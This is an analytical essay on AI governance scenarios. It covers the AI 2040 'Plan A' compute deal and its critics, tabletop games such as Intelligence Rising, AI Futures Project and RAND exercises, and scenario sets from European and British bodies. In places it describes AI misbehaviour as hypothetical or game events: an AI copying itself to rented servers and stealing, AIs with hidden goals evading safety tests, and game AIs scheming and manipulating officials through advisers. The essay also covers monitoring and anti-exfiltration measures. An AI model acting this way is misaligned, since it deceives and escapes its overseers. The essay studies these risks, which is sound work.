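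From 2030, the participating governments mostly stop companies from using better algorithms to make AI more capable, though companies may still research and publish them. Most improvement comes from adding chips, which inspectors can count. The governments set a ceiling on how capable AIs may be and raise it at the same time in both countries.

In the mid-2030s, AI development pauses with AIs at about the level of the best human experts. Nobody has to be certain that these AIs are aligned. Their data centres have such slow outside connections that copying an AI out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says these precautions could contain expert-level AIs but not a superintelligence, which is why development pauses at that level. During the pause, the AIs work on alignment and on most of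 the world's other problems.

Tom Davidson, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), describes the threat that enforces the deal, which the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China's data centres are in Canada and depend on American messages in the same way. The threat covers compute built after the deal. Each country also stores as much compute as it had before the deal, out of the other's reach.

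Change would still feel fast during the slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, according to the 80,000 Hours summary. The government pays everyone a dividend that Alexander puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

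Around 2040, when experts are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them control of things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use those things in a coup. People continue to decide ordinary policy. The AIs then build superintelligence. Alexander says the scenario puts this last step so early mainly to keep the story moving, and that if the AIs asked for more time, even until 2100, to be sure, people should agree.

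### Why the pause has a deadline

If slowing down reduces the danger, governments could hold AI at expert level for fifty years. Plan A doesn't propose this, mainly because it expects the deal to decay. Alexander compares the deal with nuclear arms control. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran, by his count, barely lasted two years. A pause spent only waiting would probably end with the race resuming.

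Technological progress also weakens the deal. If chips and algorithms keep improving, a dangerous AI that needs a city-sized data centre today might eventually need only a university's equipment, and inspectors could not find every machine that powerful.

The remaining pressure comes from the hidden 1.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project concludes that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to set off a runaway takeoff. Larsen says the team had different intuitions about this while writing and is still quite uncertain. If it would take only five years, the schedule in *AI 2040* is too slow, because the secret project would set off a takeoff before the pause ended.

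### The authors' numbers

The authors think there is a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen, Rodriguez and Cox report. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but he still thinks the alternatives are worse.

Multiplying these numbers gives a 4–17% chance (5% × 85% to 20% × 85%) that the world both follows a plan like this and avoids total catastrophe. That range covers all endings of this kind, and the story as written is far less likely.

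The case for the recommendation depends on how the 15% risk under the plan compares with the risk without it. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies keep racing. If we use 50% as a round number and treat loss of control as equivalent to catastrophe, which it may not be, adopting the plan would cut the risk by 35 percentage points. Raising the plan's chance of adoption from 10% to 20% would then cut the overall risk by 3.5 points.

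The comparison is probably too generous to Plan A. A world in which two rival governments agree on something this hard is likely to have unusually competent leaders, or to have had a frightening warning that made people careful. Such a world might have done better than average under other plans too, so some of the gap between 15% and 50% could come from those advantages rather than from the policy. Separating the two would require estimating how the same leaders would do under Plan B or Plan S.

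### How much time less compute buys

Plan A and most of its rivals assume that governments can slow AI down by controlling chips. The group estimates that a company with a tenth of the compute for research and training would take about six times as long to get through takeoff. *How Much Slower Does Takeoff Go with 10x Less Compute?* gives an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

To see why the answer isn't ten, write T for how fast the company's chips perform training calculations and S for the efficiency of its software. The model treats an AI's capability, E, as all its training added up, with each calculation worth more if the software was better at the time:

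dE/dt = T × S

If T falls to a tenth, capability at first grows a tenth as fast. But the company keeps the training it has already done, and its software continues to improve, so the growth rate partly recovers.

Software research slows as well, because experiments need compute. Suppose research effort falls by a factor r, which is less than ten. A company with fewer chips also needs better software to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is harder to find. If β measures how quickly they get harder, the slowdown settles at

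N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

The slowdown equals r if improvements never get harder (β = 0) and approaches ten if they get harder very quickly. For example, r = 4 and β = 1 give a slowdown of √40, or about 6.3.

The formula assumes that the company cuts all its uses of compute by the same proportion and that its hardware then stays constant. It also ignores the need to train some AIs from scratch, so a real cut might slow takeoff somewhat more than the formula predicts. The main uncertainty is how fast software is improving today. Another important input, the effect of experiment compute on software progress, came from polling AI researchers. The sixfold figure therefore depends partly on their opinions, and so do the economic models that reuse it.

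### What happens if the deal breaks

Davidson objects that the plan makes a failed deal more dangerous. He compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Under Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the ban on using better algorithms holds progress back. If the deal collapsed, someone could use all of that compute at once, along with every published technique that the governments had banned.

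Davidson assumes that ten times more compute makes takeoff about five times faster. A collapse in 2033 would then make takeoff 25 times faster than without the plan, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last two weeks. A collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times faster, and the same takeoff would last less than a day.

The 2040 figure is very sensitive to that assumption, because the calculation applies it four times. At the ends of the group's interval, 3.5 and 8, the takeoff would be about 150 or 4,100 times faster. A commenter on Davidson's post also objects that some things take time regardless of compute. More chips can't make a week-long experiment give its result on the first day. That makes a one-day takeoff hard to believe, but even a two-week takeoff would leave other countries very little time to react.

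They would have to notice the violation and destroy the cheater's data centres within days. Davidson doubts that they could do either reliably, but he worries most that they would choose not to attack. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would hit back. The same logic discourages enforcement of Plan A. If America cheats, China has a reason not to destroy American data centres, because America would then destroy China's.

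The exchange would also leave China relatively weaker. In the scenario's 2040, America has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If both lost everything except their stored chips, America would have 80% and China 8%. The plan also puts each side's chip factories and robots within the other's reach, because a cheater who kept them could quickly rebuild. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy, and he doubts that either government would do it.

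He suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. Such systems wouldn't hesitate, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy.

Davidson's main alternative is to freeze the amount of compute and let algorithms improve slowly. If the deal broke down, there would then be much less unused compute to exploit. But smaller AIs that match large ones through better algorithms may have to reason in forms that people can't read, whereas large AIs can reason in readable text. Better algorithms can also leak to secret projects more easily than chips can. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with better algorithms. Larsen agrees that a version of Plan A built on limiting compute could answer the objection, and adds that it would be easier to enforce than the group's own version.

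The effect of Plan A depends heavily on whether AIs that automate AI research would set off a very fast takeoff without the extra compute, which is unknown. If they would, Plan A postpones a danger that was coming anyway, but otherwise it could create that danger. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes an example in which a lack of compute prevents any such takeoff and the risk of extinction is only 10%. In that world, adding 10,000 times more compute before the deal collapses could make things much worse.

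### Could AI stay at expert level for years?

Some readers doubt that the pause could hold even if nobody broke the deal. The scenario has billions of AIs as good as the best human experts working for about five years by its own dates, though Alexander describes the plan as closer to ten. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* pointed out that Agent-4 in *AI 2027* needed only about two months, or ten years at its own speed, to work out how to build a loyal successor. With far more AIs and time, some seem likely to work out how to build a superintelligence.

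Plan A relies on stopping people from building a superintelligence, and mostly accepts that they might discover how. A superintelligence would need hardware to run on, and inspectors watch nearly all the large data centres. A reply to the commenter says that sudden design breakthroughs that need far less compute than the leading AIs use have been rare. On that view, somebody who secretly learned how to build a superintelligence still couldn't do it.

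This is a reasonable answer if the past is a good guide, but no one has ever had billions of expert-level researchers looking for such a breakthrough. Under the plan, everyone also publishes what they find. With one efficient enough design, many people could build a superintelligence on unmonitored chips, which would make the inspections useless. The objection is therefore close to fatal unless the best algorithms always need huge amounts of compute, in which case it is weaker.

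### Whether the plan starts from the right politics

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to criticise the scenario as a part-time consultant for a year. In *Selective Optimism*, his critique of the published version, he calls it an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a recommendation. Readers can't tell which events the writers want and which they included only to be realistic.

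It is unclear whether AI 2040 describes the best future its writers can imagine or only the best one they find feasible. Ngo's main example is the handover of control to AIs in 2040. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people start to trust AIs in 2039, and the handover follows a year later. Ngo thinks this is far too abrupt for most people to understand and consent to. He had advised the writers to remove every date after the deal, since the right pace would depend on how research went and what voters wanted.

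Some critics want a slower pace than the plan sets. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected many reactions to the plan, replies that slower would be better if possible, but the question is what is achievable. He may be right about this choice, but his reply also illustrates Ngo's complaint. A reader of the story can't easily tell a limit the writers want from one they think politics imposes.

Ngo also thinks the scenario focuses too much on the race with China. He expects AI to cause so much trouble at home that both governments become cautious well before superintelligence. American parties would fear each other's use of AI, and Chinese leaders would worry about keeping control of their population. Describing the situation as a race could also help cause one. He would build a treaty on regulation that already exists within each country, partly because a deal imposed from the top could help leaders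 consolidate power.

Larsen lists a "domestic-first Plan A" among the options that might compete with the original. America would regulate its own companies strictly enough to make the risk of AI takeover acceptable, which would require a long slowdown. Other countries might do the same without a treaty, and if they didn't, America could seek one later. America wouldn't have to wait for China, but it would slow down for an unknown period while China might not. The plan looks best to people who share Ngo's view that a fast takeoff isn't imminent.

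Ngo's last criticism is that AI has affected the world much less than its test scores would have led people to expect, and that the scenario doesn't explain why this gap should suddenly close. Kokotajlo replied that revenue at AI companies has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that speeding up AI research inside those companies is itself a real effect, probably the most important one. Revenue shows that people find AI useful, but it is little help in judging whether a takeoff would last one year or fifteen. The use of AI in research is better evidence, but knowing how much faster the research then goes would settle the matter.

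China's reasons for signing create a separate problem. Friedman observes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If America kept a decisive lead, China would see the deal as containment. Davidson shares part of this worry, because if the deal failed after China had caught up, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed.

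Inspection can show each government what the other is doing, but the two still have to agree on what to allow. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan contains only half a deal because it explains in detail how to make compute visible but includes no procedures for making decisions. This gap would matter most if one country wanted to raise the capability ceiling and the other didn't.

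### What scenario scrutiny can find

The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2040 as a story to apply a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who supports a policy writes a detailed, plausible account of how it succeeds and looks for places where the account becomes hard to believe. The group thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test or turn out to have unpleasant side effects. It also thinks people rarely try it, because it might make their own proposal look bad and is a lot of work to do for a rival's.

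Plan A shows how the method helps. The writers had to say where the data centres are, who can destroy them and what happens to the factories that could replace them. Davidson could then see that the threat covered most of the physical economy, and he raised the problem with the group while the scenario was still a draft.

A detailed success story can show that the writers found no contradiction in their plan. Like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, it doesn't show how likely success is, since the writers choose how clever the cheaters are and how wisely America responds, and can make even a weak plan succeed. A success story is more convincing when someone who opposes the plan chooses the difficulties, or when other people play the opponents and try to win.

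Comparisons between plans are unfair until people have written all of them in similar detail. Larsen says nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and he wants people to write scenarios for the alternatives. For now, readers know much more about what could go wrong with Plan A than with Plan S, which could make Plan S look better than it is.

The method also can't find an event that no one involved thinks of. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that *AI 2040* has no branch in which the American government takes over the AI companies, even though the government has legal powers it could use and strong political reasons to do so. The commenter doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Writing Plan A in more detail wouldn't have exposed this gap unless a writer had already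 thought of a takeover.

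## What happens when the same scenario is played many times

In a tabletop exercise, the writer no longer decides the opponents' moves, and organisers can run the same game again with new players. If the opening and rules stay the same but the endings differ, the difference comes from the players' choices or the dice. Similar endings are harder to interpret. Most people might make the same choices in that situation, or the rules might lead to the same ending whatever the players choose.

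### How a game produces an ending

Each player or team has a role with its own interests, and each turn covers a stretch of time in the story. The players say what they want to attempt, then a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice, and describes the new situation.

Intelligence Rising is the best documented of these games. Its creators describe it in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team takes any two policy actions it can think of and divides its research effort among AI technologies that build on one another. The two-action limit represents leaders' limited attention. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and they can keep their actions secret from everyone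 except the facilitator. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, military and cyber power, which help the facilitator decide whether an action works.

The highest technology on the chart is AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but under some conditions everybody loses. A game usually lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

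The facilitator has a lot of power over the ending. He may have to rule within minutes on whether a government can nationalise a company, or on how safe a new AI is. A dice roll helps with the safety ruling, but facilitators have differed somewhat in how they handle both kinds of ruling.

None of the four teams plays the AI, so its behaviour comes from the rules and the facilitator. In the AI Futures Project's game, a person plays the AI and can scheme like any other player. In RAND's exercise, the organisers write the AI's actions beforehand. The AI's behaviour is the most uncertain part of the story, and each of these methods gives somebody's opinion about advanced AI a large influence on the result.

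### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and elsewhere. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI risk. The other games usually had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

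After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form, describing the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured, such as agreements, military threats and espionage. The facilitators completed it for only 17 games. They had also written reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, but for many of the rest they had to rely on memory. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who had run the games, each listed the lessons they had drawn. Saeri, who hadn't run any, then led a session in which they grouped the lessons.

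The results are therefore the considered impressions of three experienced people, without exact counts of how often each thing happened. For example, the developers wrote that a race "generally emerges" between the companies, which could mean in 25 games or in 42. They also wrote that the companies tell governments that safety matters to them but often neglect it internally. In most games, the companies progressed faster than governments could plan for, and governments mostly adopted policies in reaction to trouble that had already started.

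Theft of AI models and research secrets was also very common, and the victims often didn't notice. A team that had played well for hours could discover near the end that it had lost its lead long before. The facilitators consider theft one of the most likely causes of a war late in the game. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI.

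The finding most relevant to governance is that good outcomes "almost always require coordination" between players who have strong reasons to compete. Coordination could mean shared research findings, joint work on safety, or regulation that applied to everyone. Pausing before developing the most advanced AI also frequently helped, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be less realistic. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes out of conviction and sometimes perhaps to gain soft power. That helped, but games with a committed champion could still end badly.

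The coordination finding tells us how often good endings had coordination behind them. A government deciding whether to negotiate wants to know how often coordination leads to a good ending, which can be a very different number. Suppose that 10 of the 43 games ended well, and that the teams had coordinated in 9 of those 10. These two possibilities would both fit:

| | If teams coordinated in 12 games | If teams coordinated in 36 games |
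|---|---|---|
| Good endings with coordination | 9 of 12 (75%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Good endings without coordination | 1 of 31 (3%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

In the left column, coordination makes a good ending far more likely, though a quarter of the coordinated games still end badly. In the right column, it helps only modestly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list international agreements and challenges to their robustness as recurring themes, which suggests that agreements failed in many games. They also recommend combining binding agreements with technical verification instead of relying on joint ventures or looser policies.

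### How much of the race was in the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems for governments, unless the governments act early on regulation or foresight. The racing in their game is therefore weak evidence that real companies would race.

The players decided whether the governments would act early, and mostly the governments didn't. This is better evidence, because the players could have done otherwise. But the rules made early action harder. A government team has two actions per turn to deal with theft, rival governments and public alarm, while its opponents' technology advances every turn. The designers made technology advance quickly partly to keep the political situation familiar to the players, since a game covering several decades would have had to invent new world politics as well.

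The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper about it, and they say they pushed its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly compared notes, so three facilitators remembering the same pattern is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America. The game represents large technology firms but gives start-ups no lasting role, even though start-ups have built many of the leading AI systems.

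Within those limits, the games suggest that the choice of players matters. Players with technical backgrounds focused on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. A series of games with engineers playing the governments might therefore end differently from one with diplomats in those roles, even under the same rules. Gruetzemacher also told Axios that who holds power in the United States is one of the biggest variables.

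In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to the game, based on newer research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their analysis. This made the 43 games they kept more alike, but comparing the two versions could have shown whether governments do better when they have better policies to choose from. If so, the old rules would explain some of the governments' failure in the original game.

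### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project runs its tabletop exercise for groups that ask, and lets others run it too. No public count of how these games ended seems to exist, and what is known about them comes mainly from participants.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Each round takes 30 minutes and covers a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable, including at training its successors. The role begins with a dice roll, which gave Adler a misaligned AI. He points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than anything a real one would come up with. A facilitator could compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more easily, but then much of the game would depend on the facilitator's guess about what a superintelligence can do.

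One participant has described two games that nearly amount to a small experiment. The first resembled Plan A, the deal recommended in *AI 2040*. The American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the participant expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the other game, called "Optimal China", China was the competent and worried actor, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The companies, the Europeans and the AI safety community behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and this time the AIs won easily.

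The participant's explanation is that what a government will accept depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. America has more computing power and more influence abroad, so without a deal it expects to win the race, at some risk of losing control to AI. China expects to lose the race and will accept almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future, so it has every reason to agree when America proposes a pause. China made a counterproposal in the Plan A game, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes a pause, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and isn't worried.

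Suppose control of the future is worth 100, and a safe deal would give each country 50. If the American government is sure it would beat China and sees a 10% chance of AI takeover, racing is worth 90 to it, so it refuses the deal. If it sees a 60% chance, racing is worth only 40, so it accepts. China would take the deal in either case, because it expects to gain almost nothing from racing. The deal therefore depends on how dangerous the American government thinks AI is, whereas in "Optimal China" the Chinese government was the worried one.

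China tried to work around this in the game. It could pull ahead on safety and put all its resources into catching up on compute, but neither gave it leverage over a leader that didn't care about takeover.

As an experiment, the pair has obvious weaknesses. Each kind of game was played only once, and a single unusual decision could have settled either. The AI's goals are also drawn at random and can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture, so the humans may have faced a more dangerous AI in one game than in the other. In "Optimal China", the AI badly wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem.

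Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier, and he would like to try again. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. If bolder players won from the same position, it would look like China lost because of how it played. If they kept losing, the bargaining explanation would be more convincing, at least for a world that works like the game.

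In both games, the worried government was also the one that proposed the deal, so the games can't separate the effect of being worried from the effect of proposing. If the bargaining explanation is right, a worried America should accept a pause even when China proposes it. Nobody seems to have published a game that tests this.

Several assumptions about AI also shaped the result. Persuasion was very powerful in these games. Beyond a certain level of capability, everyone who mattered had to have an AI adviser, and the AIs used every disagreement between humans to get closer to their goals. The participant isn't sure that real AIs will be so persuasive. The number of different AIs that mattered was another assumption. One player ran several AIs with different instructions, and the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. A commenter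 on the participant's account expects thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals instead. The organisers replied that the game did include smaller AIs, but that a few large groups dominate because compute is so unevenly distributed.

The players also found consequences that nobody had planned. At one point, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute. Taiwan makes most new chips, so a month of its production became a much larger share of the world's remaining compute, and the island became even more important to both sides. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it started to matter who was physically at the computers writing the AI's instructions. A single game is enough to bring up possibilities like these, even if nobody believes its ending.

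### Four runs of RAND's robot insurgency

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises study how officials would respond to a crisis, not who wins, and are much shorter than the other games. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at intellectual work. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

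The exercise opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. In Los Angeles, 26 people have died, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants debate what to recommend, then the story jumps ahead a week. Officials now know that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories.

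Fifty people took part in the four runs, and the groups were quite different. In the first run, 10 of the 14 participants were senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third, 9 of the 12 were junior analysts. Everyone in the fourth was a current or former government official, and three had served at the most senior level.

All four groups got stuck on who was behind the attack, because the possible answers required incompatible responses. If it was China, participants saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, America would need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, America would need to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

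Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, every group wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

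The groups agreed on most of the main problems and differed on some of the others:

| What participants raised | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | 4 |
| Whether more attacks were coming | 4 |
| Whether the government could shut down vulnerable systems | 4 |
| The need to cooperate with China against a rogue AI | 4 |
| How the public would react | 2 |
| Security and civil rights problems with built-in shutdown switches | 2 |
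| Whether ordinary communications would still be safe to use | 1 |

In both groups that discussed the public, participants disagreed about what civilians should do. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Junior analysts and former senior officials saw the same main problems, which is useful to know. But the organisers withheld the attacker's identity and asked every group, among other questions, how to respond to that uncertainty, so the groups were almost certain to agree that attribution matters. Their agreement on cooperating with China is more informative, because some groups could have preferred to act alone. However, the scenario described a threat spreading through computer systems worldwide, which makes cooperation the natural answer.

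The most valuable point may be one that came up in only one run. All four groups recommended responses that would require large-scale coordination with companies and other countries, but only one group noticed that the rogue AI had probably compromised the communication networks they would need. If that group was right, the other three groups' plans might have failed as soon as anyone tried to coordinate. The number of groups that raise an issue measures how easily it occurs to people, and the issues that few groups raise can be the more important ones.

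RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the runs weren't exact repetitions. The participants' advice also didn't affect the main events. Whatever they recommended in the first half, the second half revealed a rogue AI at large, so the four runs can't show whether good advice would have contained it. Smith and colleagues say future runs may give participants a way to identify the attacker quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, to see how much such preparations help.

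RAND has since used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials played cabinet members in groups of 15 to 20. The exercises add officials from outside the United States, but the organisers based all three on the same source, the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

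### What a thousand games could and couldn't settle

In a hypothetical game, companies either race or coordinate, and the facilitator then rolls a ten-sided die to decide whether the AI causes a disaster. Disaster follows on a roll of 1 to 8 if the companies raced, but only on a 1 if they coordinated. The players don't know these odds.

Now suppose that 1,000 groups play, and the companies race in 750 of the games. About 600 of those games end in disaster, as do 25 of the 250 in which the companies coordinate. The organisers could then report that 625 games, or 62.5%, ended in disaster.

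Playing so many games reduces one source of uncertainty in this number. If 30 out of 40 groups had raced, the true share for similar players could easily be from about 62% to 88%. With 750 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 72% to 78%. This is a real finding about how people behave in this situation, but it holds only for people like those who played, in a game where no real company or country is at stake.

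The designers chose the 80% chance of disaster after a race, so the games can't show whether it is right. If they had chosen 30%, the same thousand groups making the same choices would have produced about 250 disasters, or 25%. Someone unsure which value was right would still be unsure, however many games were played. The same is true when the outcome depends on a facilitator's habit of ruling that hurried AI projects go wrong, though a habit is much harder to notice than a number on a die.

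Designers can change the rule and play again. In this example, changing it would move the result by 37.5 percentage points, so the rule is well worth investigating. Finding out which value is closer to the truth would require evidence from outside the game, such as experiments on how often safety training fails when developers rush.

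## Exercises built on different starting assumptions

People can play a game many times without learning anything about a rule that stays the same. People who write contrasting futures change the rules on purpose, for example by having AI improve quickly in one future and stall in another.

The usual method is called morphological analysis. Authors choose a set of uncertainties, list every combination of values, discard those that contradict themselves, and write up some of the rest as stories. Listing the combinations is mechanical, but it takes judgement to choose the uncertainties and to decide which of the remaining combinations to write up. Those two choices shape most of what readers see.

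### From 512 combinations to ten endings

Özcan and colleagues wrote five scenarios with two endings each. *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web edition of the study, sorts the scenarios by two variables. The first is whether AI automates its own research and improves quickly, or levels off while companies build narrower products. The second is whether development is concentrated under one dominant actor or spread among several competitors.

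The two variables work like a map for readers, and Özcan and colleagues call each scenario's position on it approximate. Two variables with two values each give only four combinations, so they can't have produced the five scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations says its team started with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped factors that mainly cause the others, such as a global recession, and factors that mainly result from them, such as job losses.

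The nine that remained are yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether anyone knows how to align an AI too capable for people to check. Others are whether a developer has published a very powerful model for anyone to download, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have made a binding agreement to restrict dangerous AI. Together, the nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers.

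The team then looked for pairs and triples of answers to exclude. It ruled out an AI arms race in a world where AI doesn't speed up research, for example, because governments would have less reason to treat AI as a national security priority. That rule alone removes a quarter of the combinations. The Centre for Future Generations describes four such rules, which together would leave 210 combinations. The team grouped the remaining combinations by similarity into about ten stories, roughly the number it thought readers could handle.

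The team excluded some plausible combinations. For example, it left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. Such models and misuse go together in these scenarios because of the team's own rule.

The team also kept changing the stories after choosing them. Its reviewers were outside experts, including two *AI 2027* authors. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, until some of the reviewers suggested a long stand-off instead, and it published both endings. It also rewrote a takeoff ending after Chinese companies released strong open models.

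### One agreement, two endings

The scenario "Diplomacy" shows what can make two endings differ. In late 2027, a user tells an AI agent called Nova to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before its developer shuts the copies down. Frightened governments then begin to fund alignment research together.

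In February 2029 a cautious American company announces that it can't make its newest model safe to release. It asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability level, even for internal use. The two presidents agree to a weaker deal that lets companies keep developing AI internally but bars them from releasing more capable models to the public. The deal also bars anyone from publishing the most powerful models for download.

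In the ending called Licensed utopia, researchers learn within months to detect deception inside an AI, and by spring 2030 they can prevent it from scheming. The United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries then sign a treaty under which companies need a licence to build advanced AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which already inspects nuclear facilities, checks compliance. Each year the signatories vote on whether to raise the limit on AI capabilities.

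In the other ending, Unstable pause, developers switch to AIs that no longer reason in text people can read, and alignment research falls behind. Outside researchers can't help much because the release ban also stops them from using the newest models. In 2031 the leading company's CEO urges the President to reconsider, and the government allows a year-long pilot in which the company's AIs do scientific research in secure data centres. China does the same within days.

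Both endings follow from the same incident and the same agreement, so they give no reason to think that diplomacy of this kind leads to a good outcome. The endings first differ in whether alignment research succeeds. That depends partly on a hidden fact, how hard alignment is, and partly on the developers' decision to give up readable reasoning.

Licensed utopia assumes that the alignment problem is solved and, less obviously, that verification is easier than in Unstable pause. In Unstable pause, negotiators can't agree on a full halt, partly because either country could make chips in secret. The treaty in Licensed utopia should face the same obstacle, but the story never explains how inspectors would find a hidden data centre.

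The other scenarios split on quite different things:

| Scenario | Endings | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter / Decentralised mayhem | Whether one huge training run in 2027 produces a much better AI |
| Big AI | The agent economy / Silicon blackmail | Whether Europe has a competitive AI company of its own |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia / Unstable pause | Whether alignment research succeeds |
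| Arms race | Hot war / Multipolar world | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution / Loss of control | Whether most of the AIs were ever aligned |

Arms race is the only scenario whose outcome depends mainly on a government's decision. In Plateau, a failed training run leads to the happier ending. A successful run gives rivals the knowledge to build a similar model. One of them publishes it, and hackers then remove its safeguards.

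### The British government's five futures

The British government built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 in much the same way. As *AI Scenarios 2030* explains, officials chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Thirteen passed a consistency check, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, access to AI, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. A full grid would have 15,625 combinations, but the officials updated the old scenarios instead of starting again. They replaced one with a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities better. It is the only scenario with strong global cooperation.

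| Scenario | Capability | Cooperation | Governance in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Governments restrict trade in AI inputs; liability law and public distrust limit what AI may do |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | The world splits into American and Chinese spheres; Western rules barely affect Chinese AI |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Allies share safety standards, but other countries comply only partly |
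| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Two American companies dominate; other countries' access can depend on their alliances |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | Washington controls access through a partnership with the leading companies; China has nationalised its AI industry |

Enforcement is weak even in Augmented Growth, the most cooperative future. Safety techniques are good, but nobody can confirm that countries follow the shared standards, and some appear to be evading them. In Take-Off, the American government can decide who uses the best AI but can't make it obey, because the AI has acquired hidden goals and already runs critical systems.

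None of the five futures contains a treaty verified by inspections, because the scale used to score cooperation doesn't go that high. Its top score describes a world where countries agree on shared standards but still compete and build military AI. The absence of a treaty therefore doesn't show that experts consider one unlikely. The officials also left out any action by the British government so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios.

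### Tool AI and defensive technology

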